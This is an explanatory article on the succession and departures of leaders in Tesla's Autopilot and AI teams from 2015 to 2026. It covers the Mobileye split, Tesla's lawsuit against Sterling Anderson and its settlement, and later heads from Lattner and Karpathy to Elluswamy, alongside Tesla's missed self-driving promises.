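# Leadership turnover in Tesla's Autopilot and AI teams

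## What is Tesla's Autopilot program, and who has led it?

Autopilot is the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars. It steers within a lane and controls speed in traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla enabled the steering for customers in October 2015. The team that builds the system is also called Autopilot. Since 2015, about a dozen people have run that team or a large part of it, and at least nine of them have left.

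Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more expensive software option that Tesla has sold since October 2016 on the promise that the car would eventually drive itself. Ten years later, Tesla has not fulfilled that promise for ordinary owners. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 the company was promising unsupervised FSD in customers' cars "next year".

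For nearly seven years, Electrek (2026) reported, every new Tesla came with cruise control that matches the speed of the car in front and with Autosteer, which keeps the car centered in its lane. Since January 2026, new cars have come with only the cruise control. Tesla also dropped its Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot packages, according to CBT News, so buyers in the United States and Canada who want the car to steer have to subscribe to FSD (Supervised) at $99 a month. The Autopilot name remains in older cars and in job titles.

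### From Mobileye's chip to Tesla's own software

Tesla fitted its first Autopilot equipment, Hardware 1, to cars built between September 2014 and October 2016. Tesla's *Complaint* (2017) against Sterling Anderson, a former Autopilot manager, lists a camera, a radar, twelve ultrasonic sensors and navigation data among the parts. These let the car stay in a lane, change lanes when the driver asked and adjust its speed. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells vision chips and software to much of the car industry, supplied the EyeQ3 chip, which interpreted the camera image.

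Tesla replaced all this with Hardware 2 on 19 October 2016. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) carries Tesla's full announcement. The new cars had eight cameras that covered 360 degrees at up to 250 meters, twelve ultrasonic sensors with nearly twice the old range, a forward radar, and a computer with more than 40 times the power of its predecessor. The computer ran Tesla's own neural network, a program that learns from examples to recognize what the sensors pick up. Nvidia made the processors, according to a Reuters report in Fortune's *Tesla, Rivals Joust Over How to Put Self-Driving Cars on the Road* (2016). The system used nothing from Mobileye and no lidar, the laser imaging that most other self-driving projects relied on.

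The software wasn't ready, and Tesla said in the same announcement that the new cars would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control. Cars built at the start of October 2016 had all of these features, but those built at the end of the month did not.

A quarrel with the supplier, Mobileye, caused the gap. Around the start of 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was still insisting that the company would keep using Mobileye's technology (Korosec, 2016, *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*). In May 2016, a driver named Joshua Brown died in Florida when a Model S running on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer. In July, Mobileye announced that it would not work on Tesla's future systems.

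Tesla and Mobileye blamed each other for their split. Tesla said at first that Mobileye could not keep up with its product changes, and Musk called the split "inevitable" (Fortune, 2016). In September, Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla replied a day later that Mobileye had learned Tesla was developing its own vision system and had tried to make it stop, pay more and keep buying from Mobileye. According to Tesla, Mobileye withdrew when Tesla refused, and called it a safety decision (Fortune, *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye*, 2016).

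Mobileye denied only part of this. It said it knew little about Tesla's vision work beyond the existence of "a small team". Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) pointed out that Mobileye did not answer Tesla's most serious accusation, that it had threatened to cut off chips for cars already in production. Both accounts agree that Tesla had started on its own vision software before the split. The split left Tesla without a fallback, and less than three months later it was selling cars that depended on unfinished code.

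The newer cars caught up with the older ones only after an update in June 2017, and Musk told shareholders early that month that replacing the Mobileye chip had been "a tough slog", according to Business Insider's *Tesla is shaking up its entire Autopilot team at a critical time*. Anyone who ran Autopilot software during the catch-up period was rebuilding features that customers had already had.

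### One title, several jobs

Press reports have used "head of Autopilot" for at least four jobs. In the first days of January 2017, four people could have been called that. Anderson managed the program. Jinnah Hosein, on loan from Musk's rocket company SpaceX, was interim vice president of software. David Nistér was vice president of vision, the part of the system that interprets camera images, and Jim Keller, a chip designer, was vice president of hardware.

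The seniority of each job is debatable. Tesla, which was suing Anderson, described him in its complaint as a "non-technical program manager" with organizational but not technical oversight. The company had some reason to make the job sound small. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Director of Autopilot Programs departs as new VP takes helm* credited Anderson with much of the work of improving Autopilot through data from customers' cars.

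On one reading, Musk has led Autopilot all along and only his deputies have changed. The engineer Robert Rose, who led the team in 2015, reported directly to him (Fingas, 2015). So did Andrej Karpathy, whom Tesla hired in June 2017 to run AI and vision, according to Tesla statements printed in Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot*. The same statements gave Keller "overall responsibility for Autopilot hardware and software", so the team did not have a simple hierarchy. In May 2019 Musk took on more direct reports, according to unnamed sources in Electrek's *Tesla restructures Autopilot software team, Elon takes the reins*.

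This makes it hard to count the leaders Tesla has lost. Business Insider counted three in the seven months to June 2017: Anderson, Nistér and Chris Lattner, the Apple engineer who had taken over software that January. Two years later, Electrek listed Anderson, Lattner and Stuart Bowers as the main heads, with Rose and Hosein filling in, and left out Nistér and Keller. Hosein is hard to classify as a loss because he had kept his job at SpaceX throughout and went back to it full-time.

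The table lists the main positions. A dash marks a date or employer missing from the announcements and press reports used as sources, and does not mean that the person stayed.

| Holder | Post | Start | End | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Rose | Senior Director of Autopilot | May 2015 | October 2015 | Google (robotics) |
| Sterling Anderson | Director of Autopilot Programs | November 2015 | 4 January 2017 | Aurora (co-founder) |
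| Jim Keller | VP, Autopilot hardware; software too from June 2017 | January 2016 | April 2018 | Intel |
| Jinnah Hosein | Interim VP, Autopilot software | – | January 2017 | SpaceX (full-time) |
| David Nistér | VP, Autopilot vision | – | March 2017 | Nvidia |
| Chris Lattner | VP, Autopilot software | January 2017 (announced) | June 2017 | – |
| Andrej Karpathy | Director of AI and Autopilot Vision; all Autopilot software from April 2018 | June 2017 | July 2022 | – |
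| Pete Bannon | Head of Autopilot hardware | April 2018 (at Tesla since early 2016) | – | – |
| Stuart Bowers | VP, Autopilot software | 2018 | – (lost several duties in May 2019) | – |
| Milan Kovac | Director of Autopilot Software Engineering; head of the Optimus humanoid robot from early 2022 | May 2019 (at Tesla since 2016) | June 2025 | – |
| Ganesh Venkataramanan | Head of Dojo, Tesla's project for a training supercomputer | – | by August 2025 | DensityAI (founder) |
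| Ashok Elluswamy | Head of Autopilot | – | in post in April 2026, according to Teslarati | – |

Some of these posts overlapped. When Keller left for Intel in April 2018 (Fortune, 2018), Tesla gave the hardware to Bannon and the software to Karpathy (Carrier Management, 2018). Yet that year it also hired Bowers from Snap as vice president of Autopilot software. Kovac began as an Autopilot engineer and later moved to the robot (Fortune, 2025), so his 2025 exit is an Autopilot departure only if people are counted by where they started. Venkataramanan, who never ran the driving software, was chief of the Dojo supercomputer team, and roughly 20 of its members followed him to DensityAI, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI*.

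Tesla confirmed Jim Keller's hiring to Electrek in January 2016, a year before Bentley (2017), in *Tesla Hires Apple Veteran Chris Lattner to Autopilot Team*, printed the announcement about Lattner. Later summaries often get the order wrong, and one says Keller joined Tesla to replace Lattner, presumably because he took over Lattner's duties in June 2017. Even Electrek's *Tesla’s VP of Autopilot and chip guru Jim Keller is leaving* gives both 2015 and 2016 as the year Keller joined.

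Sources also disagree about Anderson's dates. Teslarati reported that he spent nearly three years at Tesla and, based on his LinkedIn profile, that he left in December 2016. But Tesla dates his offer letter to November 2014, which makes his tenure just over two years. Tesla also says that he gave notice in December and that it dismissed him on 4 January 2017.

### Robert Rose and the 2015 release

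Before joining Tesla, Rose directed flight software at Musk's SpaceX until July 2014, then spent some months at Vicarious, a machine-learning firm in which Musk had invested. Electrek reported in November 2015 that Tesla had hired him that May to get the team to version 7.0, the update that would turn on Autosteer and automatic lane changes. When it hired him, Tesla had been building cars with the necessary sensors for eight months. A Wall Street Journal investigation published in August 2017 described a team working under pressure to ship.

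In September 2016, Mobileye said it had raised safety concerns with Musk from May 2015, the month Rose started, about letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. According to Mobileye, Musk confirmed after a face-to-face meeting that Autopilot would be "hands on", but Tesla then released it with a hands-free mode. Reuters, in Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016), could not verify these exchanges, and Mobileye declined to supply evidence beyond its filing. Mobileye also gave this account during a public dispute with Tesla, more than a year after the events.

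Tesla responded that its cars warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and that it "continuously" taught them to be ready to take over. This contradicts Mobileye less than it seems to, because Mobileye wanted "technological restrictions", meaning firm limits on hands-free operation, while Tesla had warnings that a driver could ignore.

Musk conceded in September 2016 that drivers who got used to Autopilot tended to ignore its warnings. An update would temporarily lock out drivers who did so, though it still allowed up to three minutes without hands when following another car at highway speed. Musk said that this and other changes would probably have prevented the death in Florida. The same update also made Autopilot rely more on radar, so the lockout may not have been the change that would have prevented it. Still, the lockout moved Tesla some way toward what its supplier said it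 had asked for in 2015.

Evan Nakano, an engineer, also objected from inside the company. He resigned and put a warning about safety in writing, the Journal reported. This is probably the best evidence of the mood in 2015, since most of the rest comes from people looking back after a fatal crash. But it is one engineer's judgment, and it doesn't show how many colleagues shared it.

It is unclear whether Rose left for the same reason. The Journal reported that he left shortly before the October release, but it also carried Tesla's statement that no disagreement over Autopilot caused his exit. Electrek, citing his LinkedIn profile, reported that he left right after the release. He may have been protesting if he left before the release, but if he left after it, he may simply have finished the job. *Google Poaches Self-Driving Car Specialist From Tesla* (Vanian, 2015) says he spent six months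 at the company, which fits either explanation. Electrek also reported hearsay that Tesla had let him go, but this was never confirmed.

*Robert Rose*, a later biography on the website of the Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, credits him with bringing to market the first consumer car with "fully unassisted self-driving capability". This overstates what the system could do, since it needed a driver's attention throughout, and it is hard to reconcile with a resignation over safety. On balance, the case that he resigned in protest rests on a date on which the sources differ.

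He left Tesla for Google's robotics group and later co-founded the aviation company Reliable Robotics. Other Autopilot engineers left in the months after the release for Google, the drone maker Skydio and the self-driving startup Cruise, according to Electrek. Tesla then split the leadership between Anderson, who took over program management in November 2015, and Keller, who joined to lead hardware in January 2016.

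## Why did Sterling Anderson leave, and what did Tesla's lawsuit establish?

Sterling Anderson told Tesla in early December 2016 that he was leaving, just over a year after he began managing Autopilot. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2017 that the name "Full Self-Driving", under which Tesla had begun selling a new option in October 2016, was a factor in the departures of Anderson and at least two engineers. Tesla alleged in its January 2017 complaint that Anderson had been planning a rival company since the summer of 2016 with Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project until that August, and that the two wanted to make a fortune.

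### The name and the rival company

Engineers understandably disliked the name, because when Tesla announced that every new car would have the hardware for full self-driving, the new cars could not yet hold a lane. Employees told the Journal that when someone asked Anderson in a meeting how Tesla could use such a name, he answered that it was Musk's decision. He was clearly distancing himself from the name, but that doesn't mean he resigned over it.

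If Tesla's dates are right, the plan for a company came before the name was announced in October, so the announcement can't have prompted the plan. The name may still have led Anderson to go through with it, since people often discuss startups without quitting their jobs and he gave notice only six or seven weeks after the announcement. As manager of the program, he may also have known about the name well before customers did. The dates of his talks with Urmson have no bearing on why the two other engineers left.

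Two other things that summer could each have made a startup more attractive to Anderson, though that is guesswork. Mobileye broke with Tesla in July. Anderson was also running the Autopilot team during a federal investigation into a fatal crash, according to BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Against Former Head Of Autopilot*.

Anderson gave Tesla neither explanation at the time. According to the complaint, he let the company believe that he might spend more time with his family or start something that wouldn't compete with it. Shortly before, he had allegedly told an engineer that his only explanation to Tesla would be that he was going to do his "own thing for a bit". Aurora, the company he founded with Urmson, did not mention the branding in its public statements about the lawsuit either, so the evidence linking the name to his exit comes from the Journal's reporting.

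Anderson could have left both to start a rival company and because of the dispute over the name. The evidence is stronger for the rival company, which existed within weeks and which Tesla engineers joined. The dispute probably made it easier for him to leave.

### What Tesla alleged

Tesla sued Anderson, Urmson and Aurora in Santa Clara County on 26 January 2017, three weeks after dismissing Anderson. Anderson denied the allegations that follow, and no court ruled on them.

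According to Tesla, Anderson and Urmson swapped the names of good engineers at Tesla and Google, and each approached the other's colleagues so that Anderson could claim his "hands stayed clean". Anderson's non-solicitation agreement barred him from recruiting Tesla staff directly or indirectly while he worked there and for a year afterwards, so a go-between would not have protected him. Tesla also accused him of pitching to some engineers himself, and of telling one that Aurora had already met the heads of "four of the top five" carmakers.

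Tesla said the partners wanted a team in place by the end of 2016. Its complaint gives the number of offers as "at least a dozen" on the first page and "as many as a dozen" a few pages later.

When Anderson gave notice in December, he and Tesla agreed he would stay until the next Autopilot update was out, and he promised to help keep the team together. Tesla alleged that he sped up his recruiting during those weeks. On 3 January 2017, three Autopilot engineers told Tesla they were joining Aurora, though one later changed his mind. The next day, according to Tesla, Anderson took his work laptop to Urmson's home and opened a document called "Recruiting targets". Tesla dismissed him that afternoon.

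Tesla also alleged that Anderson had kept hundreds of gigabytes of confidential information on a personal hard drive, wiped his company iPhone, permanently erased files from his laptop, and altered the timestamps on others.

The timestamp allegation would be the hardest of these to explain innocently, if Tesla could have proved it. The hundreds of gigabytes may have been less serious than they sound. Tesla itself described them as backups that Anderson had "regularly" made of his laptop, as many people do. It objected that he kept making them after deciding to leave, didn't return them, and told the company he had searched for its property and found nothing more. The complaint does not identify a single Tesla design, file or piece of code among the missing data. The only two documents it names, "Recruiting targets" and "Aurora Innovation Staffing Plan", were Aurora's.

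From these allegations Tesla built six legal claims, four of them against Anderson:

| Claim | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anderson |
| Breach of the duty of loyalty | Anderson |
| Interference with contractual relations | Urmson, Aurora |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of the duty of loyalty | Urmson, Aurora |
| Interference with prospective economic advantage | Anderson, Urmson, Aurora |
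| Unlawful or unfair business practices | Anderson, Urmson, Aurora |

None of the six claims is for theft of trade secrets, although Brooklyn Law School's *Tesla Motors v. Anderson et al* catalogs the case among trade-secret disputes. Most of the complaint is about recruiting, and part of that case would be weaker today. In 2018 a California appeals court held in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* that a clause barring former employees from recruiting their old colleagues was void under the state's ban on contracts that restrain people from their work. Some federal judges in California have since applied that reasoning to other industries, including in a case brought by the self-driving company WeRide. Those rulings weaken a claim about recruiting after Anderson's dismissal, but not one about recruiting while Tesla was still paying him, when he owed it loyalty regardless of any such clause.

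Tesla described Anderson, whom the press called the head of Autopilot, as a "non-technical program manager." That description is hard to reconcile with the rest of its case, because to show that his recruiting was dangerous, Tesla had to argue that he was "intimately familiar" with the skills and performance of people working on every part of the system. "Non-technical" can only describe the job, since Anderson has a doctorate in robotics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his present employer, GM (2025).

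On the day Tesla filed the suit, Aurora called it meritless, a sign of "startling paranoia" and an attempt to stifle a competitor, according to *Tesla Sues Former Employee and Ex-Director of Google Self-Driving Project* (Korosec, 2017). Jalopnik's *Tesla Alleges Former Autopilot Manager Stole Company Secrets In Lawsuit* attributed the same words to Anderson. Aurora said it looked forward to disproving the allegations in court, but the case ended before it had filed a response. The detailed account of Anderson's last months at Tesla therefore comes entirely from Tesla.

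### The settlement of April 2017

The two sides settled on 19 April 2017, less than three months after the filing. Korosec (2017), who read the agreement, reported in *Tesla Drops Lawsuit Against Former Head of Autopilot* that Tesla agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant that it could not bring the same claims again. According to BuzzFeed News, neither side admitted that the other's claims were valid. The lawsuit therefore legally established nothing about what Anderson had done.

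Tesla got some of what it had asked for. Anderson and Aurora promised not to recruit Tesla employees for a year from 1 February 2017, four weeks longer than Anderson's contract required. Aurora agreed to name the former Tesla employees it had hired and to hand over the results of a forensic audit it had commissioned after Tesla sued. Tesla could hire an outside investigator to search Anderson's and Aurora's computers and cloud accounts at any time until 1 February 2018.

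Both sides presented the deal as a victory. Aurora stressed that Tesla had withdrawn its claims without damages, attorney's fees or any finding of wrongdoing. Tesla said the deal would let it "recover all of the proprietary information that was taken", implying that Aurora had conceded that Anderson took some. Aurora said its audit had found "no material Tesla confidential information" on its personal computers or company systems. That careful wording does not rule out information that Aurora considered immaterial, and it doesn't mention external hard drives, which were the center of Tesla's complaint.

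Still, an Aurora spokesperson confirmed to Korosec that Tesla had settled before examining the audit. If Tesla had been convinced that Aurora was holding hundreds of gigabytes of its most sensitive data, it would probably have wanted to see the results first, even with a second audit available later.

Aurora also paid Tesla $100,000, and the two companies described the payment differently. Aurora said it was reimbursing the cost of Tesla's future audit. Tesla's statement, which Electrek printed in full, mentions the payment but not its purpose. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Secrets*, a San Francisco Chronicle article in Government Technology, noted the omission. BuzzFeed News reported that the money was for legal expenses and that Tesla had confirmed receiving it for that purpose.

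The reporters who saw the agreement disagreed about the purpose of Aurora's $100,000 payment to Tesla. Korosec wrote that it was to offset the costs of the litigation, while Crosbie, in *Aurora Systems to Pay Tesla $100K After an Unusual Legal Spat*, wrote that Tesla could use it to pay for the audit. Aurora's claim that it settled "without attorney's fees" is fair only if the money was for the audit. Either way, the sum was very small compared with the startup prices Tesla had cited in its complaint.

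### Was it competition for talent?

Tesla generally attributed departures like Anderson's to the high prices companies were paying for self-driving startups. It argued that other carmakers were so anxious to catch up that they had created a "get-rich-quick environment" in which small teams with little more than a demonstration could sell themselves for as much as a billion dollars. General Motors had bought Cruise Automation, a firm of 40 people, for nearly $1 billion in July 2016. A month later Uber bought Otto, a seven-month-old self-driving truck startup, for more than $680 million.

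Departures from Google's self-driving project suggest that Tesla's argument had some merit. Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's leading engineers, left in 2016 to start Otto. Urmson resigned that August. Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu left to found the delivery-robot company Nuro, and Bryan Salesky left and later co-founded Argo AI, a self-driving company. In February 2017 Waymo, as Google's project was by then called, sued Uber and accused Levandowski of recruiting colleagues for Otto, much as Tesla had accused Anderson a month earlier. Google lost these senior people even though it had not sold cars marketed as "Full Self-Driving". Someone in Anderson's position could therefore have had reason to leave in 2016 without a dispute with Musk.

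Aurora can explain only some of the team's other departures. The Journal reported that by August 2017, Autopilot had lost at least 10 engineers and four top managers within months. That count is hard to judge without knowing how many engineers the team had and how many Tesla hired over the same period. Tesla conceded that only two of the dozen or so engineers with offers had gone to Aurora. When Electrek searched LinkedIn in April, it found "a handful" of former Autopilot engineers at Aurora, compared with almost a dozen from Uber.

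Most of the engineers stayed at Tesla, even though two well-connected founders had picked them out at the height of the boom, when Cruise and Otto were recent examples of what a stake in a startup could be worth. Their staying fits poorly with both the idea that money was emptying the team and the idea that most of its engineers were desperate to get away from Musk.

Waymo's later history is a harder test for Tesla's explanation. John Krafcik ran the company from September 2015, when it was still a Google project, until April 2021. Dmitri Dolgov and Tekedra Mawakana, who were already senior there, took over together and were still in charge in 2025. Comparing chief executives makes Waymo look better than it should, since Tesla's chief executive hasn't changed either. Dolgov is the better counterpart to Tesla's Autopilot heads, because he joined Google's project in 2009 and led its technology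 before becoming co-chief executive. At Tesla, responsibility for the driving software changed hands three times between January 2017 and April 2018.

Both companies were recruiting in the same place from what the Chronicle called a "limited pool of engineers", and Google's money may have given Waymo an advantage. But competition for talent explains the exits of 2016 and early 2017 much better than it explains the continued turnover in Tesla's top jobs afterwards.

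### Aurora and Anderson since then

Tesla had accused Aurora's founders of wanting the same quick money as Cruise and Otto, but they did not sell Aurora quickly. Anderson stayed there for more than eight years, about four times as long as at Tesla, and Urmson was still its chief executive in July 2026.

Aurora turned to trucks, and in the spring of 2025 it launched a commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). By July 2026, Aurora was operating 25 trucks and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. In October, it forecast that its 2027 revenue would be 150% above the level of late 2026, according to FleetOwner's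 *Autonomous notes* (2026).

Transport Topics' *GM Hires Aurora Co-Founder Sterling Anderson* reported that Aurora disclosed Anderson's departure in a regulatory filing in May 2025. A week later, GM named him chief product officer. He started on 2 June, responsible for the hardware, software and services of all GM's vehicles, gasoline and electric. GM introduced him as the man who had led "the team that delivered Tesla Autopilot". This gave him more credit than Tesla had, although Tesla had switched on Autopilot's steering the month before he took over the team.

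GM shut down Cruise, the company whose price Tesla had held up as a temptation, in 2024, before Anderson joined GM. His job is to bring self-driving to cars that people own. In June 2026 he said this work would eventually converge with robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). He and Kurt Kelty, another Tesla veteran, have also been pressing GM's engineers to take more risks and treat nothing as sacred (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'I want to see red'*).

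Anderson may yet run GM. People familiar with his hiring told Bloomberg that he had a good chance of succeeding Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, if he delivered the software and self-driving technology she wanted (Bloomberg, *GM's Barra Tests Anderson for CEO Job With Car-Tech Mission*, 2025). In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal named him as one of three internal candidates, alongside GM's president, Mark Reuss, and its finance chief, Paul Jacobson (cited in Alaniz, *GM Is Quietly Looking For Its Next CEO*). Days later Bloomberg reported that he was the favorite (cited in Dobler, *Laut Bloomberg ist Ex-Tesla-Manager Anderson Favorit für die GM-Spitze*, 2026).

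Mary Barra still holds the post, however. On 2 December, she told Muller (2026), in *GM's Mary Barra is "not going anywhere"*, "Will I retire someday? Sure, but not now." She declined to answer when asked twice whether she had given the board a retirement date.

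## How did the driving software pass from Chris Lattner to Ashok Elluswamy?

Chris Lattner, who created Apple's programming language Swift, took over the Autopilot software on 30 January 2017 and left on 20 June. Over the next five years, Tesla divided the job in changing ways among Jim Keller, Andrej Karpathy and Stuart Bowers, and Elon Musk took on some of it. Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer who joined Tesla in January 2014, has been the main leader of the driving software since Karpathy left in July 2022.

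### Lattner's five months

Lattner inherited the software that Tesla had put into its cars after losing Mobileye. The first release for Hardware 2 had few features and worked only up to 45 mph on highways. In a résumé that Electrek quoted the day after he left, Lattner wrote that seven major updates had brought the newer cars to "effectively parity" with Hardware 1. The updates included automatic lane changes, parking and full-speed emergency braking.

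He also took credit for a major rewrite of the neural network that interprets camera images. He wrote that the team had also built systems to collect images and video from customers' cars for training Tesla's networks. Teslarati had earlier credited Sterling Anderson with using customers' data to improve Autopilot, so it's unclear how much of this started with Lattner.

The main claim in Lattner's résumé is accurate. The newer cars did catch up with the older ones in June 2017, so Lattner lost the job in the same month that his team finished its most urgent task. If Tesla was unhappy with the results, it can only have been with how long they took, and the unfinished cars had already been on sale for three months when Lattner arrived.

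Lattner wrote that the team grew by more than 50% in his time, so Tesla was evidently hiring faster than people were leaving. But the Wall Street Journal counted at least 10 engineers who left, and they may have included the people who knew the code best.

Tesla told reporters that Lattner "just wasn't the right fit" and that "we've decided to make a change". Lattner tweeted that Tesla "isn't a good fit for me after all" and asked to hear about jobs for "a seasoned engineering leader", according to Engadget's *Tesla reshuffles its Autopilot self-driving team*. The headline of Reuters' *Tesla's Autopilot Software Head Quits After Less Than 6 Months* (2017) says he quit, but Tesla's wording sounds more like a dismissal. His public request for work suggests that he had no job lined up, so the break was probably sudden.

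Lattner has spoken warmly of the company since he left. In the *Chris Lattner* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded while he worked at the chip designer SiFive, he compared Musk with Steve Jobs. He said both were visionary and "very demanding", but Musk focused more on technology and Jobs more on how a product felt to people. He also said that leaders shouldn't just give orders from the top and should make it safe for people to object. He was answering a general question about leadership, so this isn't good evidence of a complaint about Musk. There is no documented cause for the break beyond these remarks.

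### Karpathy, Bowers and Musk's direct control

Tesla split Lattner's job between Keller and Karpathy. Keller was responsible for the software, but Karpathy led its most difficult part, the vision system, and reported directly to Musk rather than to Keller.

Karpathy came from OpenAI, the Musk-backed AI lab. Tesla's announcement, which Electrek published, focused on his Stanford doctorate in computer vision and the deep-learning course he had created there, and mentioned no experience running a large engineering team. Tesla apparently wanted a researcher to work on the vision problem and expected Keller to manage the rest.

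That arrangement lasted ten months, until Keller left in April 2018 and Karpathy inherited all the software. Bowers joined as vice president later that year, and by the spring of 2019 Electrek was describing him as in charge of the software and Karpathy as head of AI and vision. Karpathy therefore either ran all the software only briefly or shared control of it.

Bowers and Karpathy presented Tesla's progress at Autonomy Day, an investor event in April 2019. Tesla fired several people from the Autopilot teams shortly before the event and in the days after it, Electrek's sources said. A few weeks later, Musk reorganized the software team. He took several responsibilities away from Bowers and promoted some of the people under him, who then reported directly to Musk. Tesla also let several other senior engineers go.

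Milan Kovac was among those promoted, becoming director of Autopilot software engineering. He had joined the team as a staff software engineer in April 2016 and moved up after three months, according to Teslarati.

Everything known about this reorganization comes from unnamed sources, and Tesla had not answered Electrek's request for comment when the story ran. Electrek blamed the turnover on Musk's aggressive timelines and the difficulty of working for him, though it added that turnover was high across the self-driving industry. The sources did not say what Bowers had done wrong, if anything. Musk's motive is less clear than the effect, which was to remove a layer of management between him and the engineers a month after he promised investors that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year.

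### Karpathy's exit

Karpathy stayed for five years, longer than any outsider who had run the software before him. He became the public face of the program, and Musk seemed to have mixed feelings about that. In December 2021 Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Karpathy was "awesome", but that people would give both of them "too much credit". Fortune (2022) read this as a possible sign that Elluswamy and Kovac would play bigger roles, and they took on those roles four months later.

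In March 2022 Musk announced that Karpathy was taking a sabbatical. Karpathy said he already missed the job and looked forward to coming back, but on 13 July he said publicly that he was leaving Tesla.

In his farewell post in July 2022, Andrej Karpathy called leaving Tesla "a difficult decision to part ways". He wrote that Autopilot had "graduated from lane keeping to city streets" in his time there, and that he had no concrete plans beyond returning to technical work, open source and education. That October he told Lex Fridman that he had drifted into a managerial job full of meetings, which wasn't what he enjoyed most. He went back to OpenAI in early 2023.

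There were also less comfortable explanations for Karpathy's departure. *The chief brain behind Tesla's acclaimed self-driving program is out* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that days before the announcement, Tesla had laid off about 200 people on his team who handled a key step in training the networks. Version 11 of FSD, which was supposed to merge the separate programs for highways and city streets, was also badly late. The investor Gary Black argued that Karpathy wouldn't have left if full self-driving had been close.

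Black was right that it wasn't close, but Karpathy's departure was weak evidence for that. People leave successful projects too, and Karpathy's explanation fits what he did next. The layoffs can't have caused a sabbatical that began months earlier, though they may have made it easier for him not to return.

Karpathy also played down his own importance. Autopilot was the work of "hundreds of strong engineers who very much know what they're doing", he tweeted, and "I was only one part of that effort". The software kept improving after he left, as his remark suggested it would.

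### Elluswamy's rise

Hetzner reported that Elluswamy and Kovac jointly took over Karpathy's role. But Kovac had already moved to the Optimus robot project in early 2022, when, he later said, it consisted of "nothing but a couple Kuka arms arranged upside-down". (Kuka makes industrial robots.) He kept Autopilot engineering in his title until 2024, so the two probably never fully divided the work, but Elluswamy was mainly responsible for the cars.

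Unlike Lattner, Karpathy and Bowers, whom Tesla had recruited from other companies, Elluswamy had risen inside the team. He started as an Autopilot software engineer 21 months before customers got Autosteer, so Teslarati inferred that he was probably one of the team's first members. He became a senior engineer in June 2016 and a senior staff engineer in September 2017. By the time he took over from Karpathy, he had worked under or alongside every earlier head of the program.

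In October 2016 Tesla promoted Full Self-Driving with a video of a Model X driving through California, with a caption claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elluswamy testified about the video in July 2022, the month Karpathy left, in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla had crashed on Autopilot in 2018.

Reuters reported the deposition in January 2023. Elluswamy said that the car had followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping, which customers' cars did not have. Drivers had to take over during practice runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. Elluswamy testified that the team made the video at Musk's request to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016.

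That distinction may well describe what the engineers thought they were doing, but viewers couldn't have got it from the caption. The testimony is unusually good evidence because Elluswamy gave it under oath while still a Tesla director, and he had no obvious reason to make the company look worse. It didn't hurt his career, and Tesla made him vice president of AI software in late 2024, around when it made Kovac vice president of Optimus.

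Kovac left in June 2025. He wrote that he had been away from home too long and needed to be with his family abroad, and that this was "the only reason" he was leaving. He announced his departure at the end of the week in which Musk fell out publicly with President Trump and Tesla's shares had a record one-day loss of value, but no connection to either event has emerged. *Departure of Tesla's humanoid robot boss caps tough week for Elon Musk* (Mathews, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Elluswamy was to take over Optimus.

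The robot team soon lost another leader. Ashish Kumar, who had led AI for Optimus, moved to Meta as a research scientist in September 2025, after just over two years at Tesla. Meta was offering very large pay packages to AI researchers at the time, but Kumar denied leaving for money and gave no other reason. "Financial upside at Tesla was significantly larger," he wrote in a post reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla Optimus AI Lead Departs for Meta*.

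Elluswamy's title varies with the source. In July 2026 Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* called him vice president of AI software, Smart Cities Dive called him an executive officer of Tesla, and in October Lambert called him head of AI. He has wider responsibilities than Lattner or Bowers had. They cover the software for customers' cars and robotaxis and, since Kovac's exit, the robot. On earnings calls, he also answers investors' questions about dates.

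### Did the promises slip when the leaders changed?

Musk made most of the promises himself. The table lists the main promises and releases alongside the people who were in charge of the software at the time.

| Promise or release | Who ran the software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to New York without a driver's help by the end of 2017 (promised October 2016) | Anderson and Hosein at the promise; Keller and Karpathy at the deadline | Missed |
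| More than a million robotaxis in 2020 (promised April 2019) | Bowers and Karpathy at the promise; Karpathy and Musk's direct reports at the deadline | Missed; first pilot in June 2025 |
| FSD beta, a test version for city streets | Karpathy, then Elluswamy | Small group of customers in October 2020; all North American buyers of FSD in November 2022 |
| One end-to-end neural network for city driving | Elluswamy | Reached customers in early 2024 |
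| Robotaxi pilot in Austin | Elluswamy | June 2025, with safety staff in the cars |
| Robotaxis in 8–10 metro areas by the end of 2025 (promised October 2025) | Elluswamy | Missed |
| Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | Elluswamy | Expected around the second quarter of 2027 |

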